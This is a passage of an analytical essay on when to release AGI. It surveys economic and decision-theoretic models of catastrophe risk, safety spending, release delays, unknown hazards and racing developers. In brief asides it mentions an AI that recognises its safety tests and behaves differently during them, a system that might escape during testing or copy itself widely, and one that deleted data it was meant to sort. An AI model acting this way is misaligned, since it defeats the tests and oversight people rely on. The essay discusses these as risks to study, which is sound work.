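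Waiting is worse than releasing now if it reduces W below about 1.84. The value of waiting also depends on D, the size of the catastrophe, because information is worth most to someone who is close to undecided. At a D of 18, q* is exactly 10 per cent, so releasing now has an expected value of zero, while waiting has an expected value of 0.75. At a D of 8, the developer would release the system whether q was 2 or 18 per cent, so there is no point in waiting to find out which.

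Real tests would reveal less than this one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If our developer could run one such test immediately and for free, a failure would raise the developer's estimate of q from 10 to 16.4 per cent, still just below q* when D is 10. The developer would therefore release the system whatever the result, and a single test would be worthless, though repeated failures would change the decision. Bostrom notes that tests like these are better at identifying a terrible system than at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They also help only if the people in charge act on the results.

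### How much risk is faster growth worth?

So far the values of W and D have been invented. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) derives them from assumptions about how much people value income and survival. In his first model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10 per cent and carries a small chance of extinction.

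Another year of using the AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate exceeds the chance of extinction that year multiplied by the value of a year of life. Jones puts that value at about six years of consumption in the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent annual risk, the gain exceeds the loss of 6 per cent, so society should start using the AI. At a 2 per cent risk, the loss is 12 per cent and society should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

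As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If the AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, society should therefore stop using it once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before. Society then stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has taken a 4 per cent risk.

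Jones's second model is closer to the decision about AGI. In it, society takes a single gamble, which either kills everyone at once or delivers the benefits. The highest acceptable risk is the same break-even probability as q*. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives infinite consumption | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
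|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1 per cent is low for a chance at infinite wealth because there is little well-being left to gain. When γ is 2, Jones's figures imply that the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that any amount of consumption could provide. Once Jones discounts later years, ordinary growth would deliver half of the remaining seventh anyway. The most that anyone should risk for the other half is therefore one-fourteenth, or about 7.1 per cent.

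Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. When γ is 2 and growth is 10 per cent, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent, even though Jones gives later years less weight. He treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

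Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too.

### Paying for safety

Jones's first paper leaves out safety work, but in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) he assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output in response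 to a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent.

In his central case, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. If the original risk is 0.5 per cent, the best share falls to 8.3 per cent. In most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1 per cent of output is justified.

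The weak point in Jones's model is its assumption about how much risk spending would remove. If spending a year's output would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, his equation gives a best spending level of zero. Nobody has good evidence on which assumption is closer to the truth, and Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. Money may also be a poor substitute for time if researchers have to finish one experiment before they know what to try next.

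In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They prefer it to arguments about the vast number of possible future people, which would support precautions even if they required extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They don't think democratic governments can base policy on those arguments.

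### Gradual adoption

A government can also slow the use of a technology without stopping it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but might also be misused, and society learns about the risks over time. In this model, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Early caution limits the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful, which matters more when the damage is hard to undo.

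Surprisingly, they find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress makes slower adoption better. One explanation is that when progress is fast, most of the benefits and damage lie in the future. Society then gains little from using the technology this year compared with what it could lose by depending on the technology before learning that it is dangerous.

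Firms do not choose the path that is best for society when other people bear some of the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough, and Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors could work best. The economist Joshua Gans finds that, in many cases, making firms pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. That may well be true of a faulty medical system, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

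The case for gradual adoption is strongest when restricting where an AI system is used also limits the harm it can do. A government can, for example, allow a system in warehouses before allowing it in hospitals. But a misaligned AGI might cause harm outside the places where it is allowed, so this argument supports slow adoption of weaker systems more directly than a gradual release of AGI.

### Lives lost while waiting

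Bostrom makes the strongest case against a long delay. He compares building AGI to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He objects to comparing it with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play are not already dying. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Releasing superintelligence now then raises life expectancy if

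(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any q below 97 per cent. Even if success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This compares releasing AGI immediately with never releasing it. If delay makes AGI safer, waiting may be better than either. Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts q by a fixed proportion each year while people keep dying at the usual rate. These are some of the optimal waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

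| Yearly cut in q | Starting q of 5% | Starting q of 20% | Starting q of 50% | Starting q of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release now | Release now | Release now | Release now |
| 10% | Release now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Rearranging his formula shows when to stop waiting. The developer should release once q has fallen to

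(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI (2.5 per cent), m₁ is the rate after it (0.07 per cent), and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces q. If q falls by 10 per cent a year, release becomes worthwhile once q is down to about 19 per cent. If q falls by 90 per cent a year, the developer should wait until it reaches 1 per cent. The developer in the running example can cut q from 10 to 1 per cent in a year, so it should wait almost exactly a year. The leading argument against long delays therefore still supports a short one when safety work reduces risk this quickly.

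Bostrom would prefer to reach AGI quickly and pause just before full release. Researchers could then study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, and they might use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects progress to be fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause, so the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. This depends on whether researchers can study the system safely. If it might escape during testing, much of the danger comes before the pause can help.

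Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, which comes from spreading deaths evenly over 40 years, also overstates the harm of short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only about 0.8 per cent of 8 billion people. The current rate is lower because most people alive today are likely to die decades from now. If we use that rate and suppose that q falls by 10 per cent a year, release becomes worthwhile when q reaches about 6 per cent instead of 19. A developer whose q was 10 per cent should then wait, although Bostrom's rate favours immediate release. His rate is more reasonable for a delay of several decades, during which today's population would grow old.

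The larger disagreement is about whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and says that a full answer would have to include other factors. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays could be best if future generations count and waiting makes extinction less likely. For someone who counts future generations, the main drawback of waiting a year is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance were 0.1 per cent (an invented figure) and safety work still cut q by 10 per cent a year, then under the same formula it would be better to wait until q was about 1 per cent.

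Among people alive now, those who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early release of AGI, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. Better medicine would lengthen it. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years, even without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

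He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might move the work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban. Faster computers might accumulate in the meantime and make progress more sudden when the pause ended. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they are worse for an international ban than for a leading developer that delays its own release by a few months.

### Can safety work make things worse?

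In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that making AI safer could be dangerous. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. Chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. Their argument about AI has four premises.

1. A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
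3. With safety work, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose the first failure would do 1 unit of harm without safety work and 10 units with it. If failure is certain either way, safety work makes things worse. But if safety work cuts the chance of ever having a failure to 5 per cent, the expected harm falls from 1 to 0.5. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people, and that preventing harm takes precision that causing it does not. Their reply is fairly convincing for failures as they define them, events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, but less so for extinction, which may never happen.

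The argument also holds only if the size of the first failure is a good guide to the total harm. A climber's fall ends the climb, but developers might continue after a small AI disaster and cause a larger one later. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it saves 2,000 people. They answer that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters are coming, and that an early one might lead people to prevent them. That is possible, but the argument then depends on how people react to a disaster as well as on the four premises.

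Even if all four premises are true, they do not count against every precaution. If a developer postpones more powerful systems, AI will be less powerful when it first fails, so the second premise supports the delay. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their view. Their objection is strongest against precautions that make AI seem safe enough to attract more money and speed up its development, much as chalk helps the climber go higher. A year of safety work could have this effect, so a developer should consider what it will build next as well as whether the current system has become safer.

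### What the assumptions decide

These models can show what follows from a set of values and beliefs about AGI, but not whether that set is right. Bostrom's 97 per cent limit assumes that a year of life is equally valuable whenever it comes. If people discount future years by 3 per cent annually, his formula gives 44 per cent. Jones's limit for infinite consumption ranges from 2.6 to 93 per cent depending on γ alone. Economists can estimate γ from people's choices about ordinary incomes and risks, but nobody has had to weigh a 55-fold rise in consumption against the survival of humanity.

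Safety progress is just as uncertain. The 10 and 90 per cent yearly cuts in Bostrom's table are possibilities he chose to explore. The calculations can also go wrong. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to include safety pauses. He reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had affected the results on how long to pause. With the code corrected, some pause was best in some cases.

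A developer could reduce one of these uncertainties by recording its estimate of q before and after each stretch of safety work. A fall in the estimate would be weak evidence of progress if the same engineers made both estimates and wanted to release the system. Independent estimates would be more useful, especially those from people who had tried to make the system fail.

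## Reasoning about hazards nobody has identified

Independent estimates of q can still share a mistake, because two teams may rely on the same faulty argument or overlook the same hazard. Different kinds of mistake need different remedies, although people tend to call them all "unknown unknowns". The argument behind an estimate may be wrong, it may be unclear how bad the worst outcomes could get, or the list of outcomes may be incomplete. Only an outcome missing from the list is an unknown unknown in the strict sense.

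### When the argument behind an estimate is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

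where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. In their example the argument looks solid, so there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The last term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, while the rest of the formula adds about one in a billion. A reader of the report should therefore think the catastrophe about a thousand times likelier than the report's figure. If it did happen, a mistake in the argument would be a much better explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

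Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate by Cokol and co-workers that between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model fits the theory and the problem, and whether the calculations are correct. If each had a 99 per cent chance of being right, all three would be right about 97 per cent of the time. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. With AGI the theory is the bigger worry, since nobody has a well-tested account of how a system more capable than its makers would behave.

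The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a good test of the limits of this reasoning. Some people feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That is far smaller than the chance that physicists have made a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a mistake is also one in a million, the combined chance is one in a trillion. That is vastly higher than Mangano's figure, but among 8 billion people it still amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death. Allowing for mistakes can therefore raise the estimated risk enormously without giving a reason to switch the machine off.

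A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose another team also estimates the risk at one in a billion by an unrelated route, again with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. The chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe in that case is still one in a thousand, the overall probability falls to about two in a billion. AI developers would find it hard to get this benefit if they all used similar tests and made similar assumptions about what their systems could hide.

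The same correction lowers a very high estimate. Someone might have an argument that AGI has a 99 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and without it they would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, their overall estimate should be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 81 per cent.

The possibility of error can move an estimate in the middle either way, depending on what probability the person would give without the argument behind it. Suppose the engineers' 10 per cent comes from an argument with a one-in-three chance of being flawed. If they would put q at 1 per cent without that argument, their overall estimate falls to 7 per cent. If they would put it at 40 per cent, their estimate rises to 20 per cent, which is above the break-even probability of one in six in the running example. The possibility of error is therefore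 a strong reply to anyone who claims that an AGI catastrophe is practically impossible, but it doesn't justify raising every estimate.

### When nobody knows how bad the worst cases are

Climate economists have debated extreme losses most thoroughly. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Weitzman (2009) asked what people today should give up to secure one more unit of consumption in a future that might be ruined. An extra unit is worth more to someone who has little. If consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, an extra unit is worth C^(−γ) times its value today, where γ has the same meaning as in Jones's models. If γ is 2, the extra unit is worth 4 times as much to someone who has lost half their consumption and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99 per cent.

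The next step is to assign a probability to each loss. Suppose that y, the logarithm of C, follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its tails are thin, meaning that extreme outcomes become improbable very quickly. If analysts know how wide the curve is, the expected value of an extra unit is finite, because as losses deepen, their probability falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises.

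In practice analysts have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true curve may be wider than it looks. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data gives a Student-t distribution, which looks much like the normal curve in the middle but has fatter tails. If analysts know the mean and have ten observations, an outcome five estimated standard deviations below the mean has a chance of about 1 in 3,700. If they knew their estimate of the width was exactly right, the chance would be about 1 in 3.5 million.

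As losses deepen, their probability now shrinks only like 1/|y|ᵐ, where m rises with the number of observations, while the value of an extra unit grows like e^(γ|y|). An exponential eventually grows faster than any power, so the product of the two grows without limit and the expected value of an extra unit is infinite, however many observations the analysts have. Weitzman proves a version of this for a wide class of distributions and calls it the dismal theorem.

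The infinity disappears if consumption cannot fall below some floor. Weitzman ties the floor to the value people place on staying alive. If that value is 100 times a person's consumption, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's level, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth 10,000 times what it is worth now. If the value is 1,000 times consumption, the floor is about 0.1 per cent and an extra unit is worth a million times as much. The result may therefore depend heavily on an unknown number applied to conditions that nobody has seen.

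The Yale economist William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), and again in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), that the theorem needs very special assumptions. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it is to hit the earth, even at a probability of 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. People don't behave this way, and Nordhaus doesn't think they should.

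Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail does not always make the expected value of extra consumption infinite. In his simplified version, the probability of consumption falling to a very low level c is roughly proportional to cᵏ, and the expected value of an extra unit is finite whenever k + 1 is greater than γ. He examined falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates of k were around 4, though for the worst collapses k was nearer 2.3. Even then, the expected value would be infinite only if γ were at least 3.3, and every value in Jones's table is lower than that. But these were national collapses, and other countries could still trade, send aid or take in refugees. The record also cannot include a collapse that nobody survived, so it is a poor guide to extinction.

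His best objection is that the theorem contains no policies. The worst outcomes matter to a decision only if the decision changes their probability or severity. An asteroid too large to deflect, for example, might account for most of the expected loss, but it would give no reason to choose one asteroid defence over another.

Weitzman had answered the earlier critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepts that real losses are finite and that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid them, but he objects that once economists cut off the tail to remove the infinity, the result still depends on exactly where they cut it. Nordhaus's own climate models use the same kind of utility function, so if it behaves absurdly in extreme cases, that is a problem for those models too. Weitzman wants economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis but to report how much their answers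 change under different assumptions about the extremes. Weitzman (2011) restates the argument and says he is much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus agrees that severe tail events need careful attention, and his examples include asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement".

The theorem's lesson applies better to D than to q. A probability cannot exceed 1, and a developer who thinks q is equally likely to be 2 or 18 per cent faces the same expected loss as one who is sure it is 10 per cent. But suppose nine in ten AGI catastrophes would cause a loss of 1 and the tenth a loss of 1,000. The average loss is 100.9, and about 99 per cent of it comes from the rare case. An estimate of D based only on a typical catastrophe could be too low by a factor of about a hundred.

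### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

Philosophers and economists often call the problem of missing outcomes "unawareness". Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) found it discussed as "unforeseen contingencies", "unknowledge" and "bolts from the blue", among other names. At first there seems to be nothing useful to say about it, because anyone who could describe the missing outcome would no longer be unaware of it.

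Steele and Stefánsson (2021) point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that, despite this difficulty, people do seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A traveller can't list what will surprise her in a country she has never visited, but she can reasonably expect more surprises there than at home. Similarly, if three of a developer's last ten systems had a serious fault that nobody had thought to test for, the developer should expect roughly a 30 per cent chance of another such fault in the next system, and a higher chance if that system is very different. The developer can infer little about catastrophe from this record, because three faults that weren't catastrophic are too few to show that such faults never are.

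*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives a theory of how people revise their probabilities after discovering a possibility they had not considered. The new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion to what each had. Suppose engineers start with a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome, 6 per cent of catastrophe from misalignment and 4 per cent of catastrophe from misuse. They then discover another route to catastrophe and give it 10 per cent. The old figures shrink by a tenth, to 81, 5.4 and 3.6 per cent, and q, the total chance of catastrophe, rises from 10 to 19 per cent. If they had instead discovered a new route to a good outcome and given it 10 per cent, q would have fallen to 9 per cent. The rule therefore supports neither caution nor speed in general. It also fails when the discovery casts doubt on the old estimates. If engineers learn that a system can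 recognise its safety tests and behave differently during them, they should lose confidence in every favourable result those tests produced.

A later model by Karni and Vierø (2016) covers people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. Such a person acts as if "something else" were on the list of possible consequences, with its own probability and value. This is a sensible way to account for unknown consequences, but the model only represents the beliefs behind a person's choices. It can't be used to work out what the probability and value should be.

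*Unawareness as a computational constraint* argues that people overlook possibilities because they have not had time to work out what their own knowledge implies, so more deliberation can make the chance of a surprise as small as they like. It compares people to chess engines, which search ahead through possible moves. Searching ahead works well in chess, where the rules are complete from the start, but less well when people are missing a fact about the world. Scientists listing the century's dangers in 1930 would not have included nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938.

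That example comes from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Dickens (2020) uses Ord's estimates to argue that the worst dangers may be ones nobody has found yet. These are some of Ord's estimates.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
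|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |

Natural dangers are near the top, followed by those people created in the twentieth century, then those that depend on future technology. If the pattern continues, the next discoveries could be worse. Some undiscovered dangers may already exist. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, but researchers did not identify nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, until the early 1980s.

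The pattern behind this argument is in Ord's own judgements, so it may reflect how people think about new dangers rather than the dangers themselves. A danger with no track record can easily look large. Humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries of asteroids, which keeps that estimate low, but it has no such record with engineered viruses. Dickens doubts this explanation because modern technology makes most of human history a poor comparison, though he is no more than 50 per cent confident in his main argument. He also reports one of the few other published estimates, by Pamlin and Armstrong, who put the danger from unknown causes at 0.1 per cent over a century, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure.

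Most of Ord's 1 in 30 doesn't count against AGI, because Ord lists misaligned AI separately and a safe AGI might help people find or prevent the other unforeseen dangers. If so, waiting for AGI would leave people exposed to some of that risk for longer. Spread evenly, 1 in 30 per century is about 1 in 3,000 per year, which is tiny beside the nine percentage points that the developer's year of safety work would remove from q. It would matter more over a delay of several decades. The developer's calculation still lacks a figure for unknown ways in which AGI itself could go wrong. Stefan Schubert makes this distinction in a comment on the essay, where he says there may be few new categories of danger but many undiscovered dangers within the familiar ones.

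### Do unknowns favour caution?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Cowen (2023) says nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a technology as important as AI. Nobody at the start of printing foresaw that it would lead to religious wars and the scientific revolution, yet he thinks the world was right to accept it. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific future is unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks that arguing about extinction makes people gloomier than they should be, because it is easier to describe how everything might collapse than how it might hold together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", although he supports work on making AI safer and has funded some.

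The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that since nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. He imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth, and points out that being unable to predict what it would do would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander tries several ways of rescuing Cowen's argument, and none works. The first is that extinction is unlikely because about a hundred major inventions have not caused it. But one could instead count the dozen or so times a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced the one before, which suggests a rate close to 100 per cent, and neither comparison is obviously the right one. The second is that extinction deserves 1 per cent because it is only one of a hundred possible futures, but anyone can lower that figure by describing more futures in finer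 detail. The third is that nobody has proved AI will kill everyone, but a lack of proof doesn't make the probability zero.

Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. He adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 per cent. That rule has the same weakness as the count of a hundred futures, because the result depends on how the options are divided, and ignorance alone is no reason to prefer one division over another. If the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets a half, but if they are "catastrophe", "stagnation" and "great benefits", catastrophe gets a third.

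Alexander says less about Cowen's better point that the world cannot stay as it is. Cowen thinks that American dominance may be ending and that the long period without radical technological change certainly is. If so, holding back on AI also leads to an unpredictable future, possibly one in which China builds the decisive systems. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats waiting as risk-free. But Cowen also says of the coming changes that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad", and he expects little from international cooperation. If nobody can foresee how AI will turn out, he needs to explain why he can make these forecasts.

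Philosophers call a more general version of this problem cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost anything a person does can change who meets whom, and therefore who exists centuries later. The effects people can foresee may be a tiny part of the total, so Lenman doubts they are a good basis for judging an action by its consequences.

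Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these hidden effects should not trouble anyone. There is no reason to think that sparing a stranger is more or less likely to lead to a tyrant's birth than not sparing her, so those possibilities cancel. The harder cases are those where people have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them, because then they can't assume that the effects cancel. For example, a year's delay to AGI might give governments time to agree on safety rules, but it might also let careless developers catch up.

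In the earlier example without rivals, the year of safety work was worth 1.08 more than immediate release, before subtracting any losses from delay. If the overlooked effects of waiting are as likely to be good as bad, the developer should still wait. If they might average anything from −2 to 2, and nothing favours one end of that range, the developer can no longer tell from the calculation whether to wait. Defending caution then requires showing that unknown effects count more heavily against release than against delay.

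Irreversibility is one possible reason to wait. Even if good and bad surprises are equally likely, waiting has option value, because a developer that has not yet released a system can still cancel the release if the surprise is bad. But this works only if the surprise appears before release. Delay can also do irreversible harm, to people who die during it or to the world if a less careful rival releases first.

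Another argument is that complex systems are easier to damage than to improve. A random change to a working computer program is far more likely to break it than to make it better, and a civilisation also depends on many parts working together. Cowen treats the ease of destruction as a reason to distrust gloomy arguments, but it could also make gloomy outcomes more likely. Technological change is less random, though, because people choose technologies that look useful and repair or abandon many that cause harm. This helps explain why printing turned out well. The argument is strongest when a change is too fast or too widespread for anyone to correct. That could easily be true of a misaligned AGI, but it probably isn't true of a customer-service chatbot.

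The chance to learn about unknown hazards can be a reason either to release AI systems or to delay them. Releasing weaker systems reveals faults that no laboratory would have found. Yet researchers worked out the possibility of nuclear winter without anyone fighting a nuclear war, so people can sometimes discover a hazard before suffering it. Delay helps with this only if somebody uses the time to look for hazards. Learning may also come too late. Weitzman doubts that people can rely on changing course after seeing signs of a climate disaster, because about 35 per cent of any added carbon dioxide is still in the atmosphere a century later. An AGI that had copied itself widely might be just as hard to remove.

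Each of these reasons makes unknown hazards a stronger argument against a sudden, irreversible release than against a short delay for research. These reasons support an indefinite ban much less well than a short delay, because the benefits of learning shrink over time while the other dangers of waiting add up.

### Whether regulators may act without a number

Governments have to justify restrictions to people who may not share their fears. *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter in which computer scientists criticize claims about AI, argues that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. It also argues that the state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

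In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) answers that this principle would invalidate a great deal of existing law, since governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He thinks a meaningful chance of catastrophe can justify regulation through maximin. He describes California's SB 1047, a safety bill for advanced AI models that the governor later vetoed, as a small step in the right direction. He accepts that a regulator might still decide against a rule because its likely benefits were too small, but he thinks a lack of precision alone should not settle the matter.

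Price makes a similar point about *Challenger*. The engineers who feared for the shuttle also had no large statistical trials to draw on and relied on expert judgement. NASA could not avoid a decision by waiting for better numbers, because not launching was also a choice.

Tokson also defends the estimates. He argues that experts can divide the danger into steps and find precedents for each. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system deleted all the data it was supposed to sort quickly. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an overall figure. These precedents make the danger easier to take seriously, but they do not determine its probability. Someone who pointed instead to dogs and wheat, which have flourished under human control, would get a much lower figure for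 the last step. Tokson's legal argument does not need precise estimates, so it is stronger without this defense.

Letting regulators act without good numbers is still dangerous. An official could invoke an unknown hazard against anything, and no court could check the claim. Steel's requirement that a precautionary rule specify how much evidence it needs would limit this. A record of serious surprises from similar systems could count as evidence, but the possibility that a new system has undiscovered faults is too general, since that is true of every new product.

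A ban is hard to defend if its supporters can't say what it would prevent, but some measures help against many hazards at once. Dickens suggests that unknown risks are a reason to spend relatively more on making civilisation robust in general. Pamlin and Armstrong propose monitoring for early signs of trouble, better risk assessment and more research on unknown risks. For AI, a government could require developers to keep a reliable way of shutting a system down and to report unexpected behaviour. Regulators could also use the reports to learn which kinds of system surprise their developers most often.

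## Formal models: how rivalry lowers safety

A developer that reports every surprise to its regulator may still cut its testing short if it thinks a rival is about to release. How much testing it cuts depends on how close the rival is, how much safety work slows the developer down and how much it minds losing. Game theorists have built models that use these quantities to calculate a probability of catastrophe.

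### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a catastrophe, so q is 1 − s. Capability mostly decides who wins when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by choosing a lower safety level.

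A team values its own success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity equals (W + L)/(W + D). In the running example, W is 2, L is 1 and D is 10, so e is 0.25.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. What happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε? Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e if the AI works, which has probability s, so the team gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous. That costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its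 safety level when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 1, s is one half in equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, success would be certain and each would have an even chance of achieving it, so the expected payoff would be 0.5.

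Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its equilibrium safety level is

s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning safely. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each sets its safety at half its capability.

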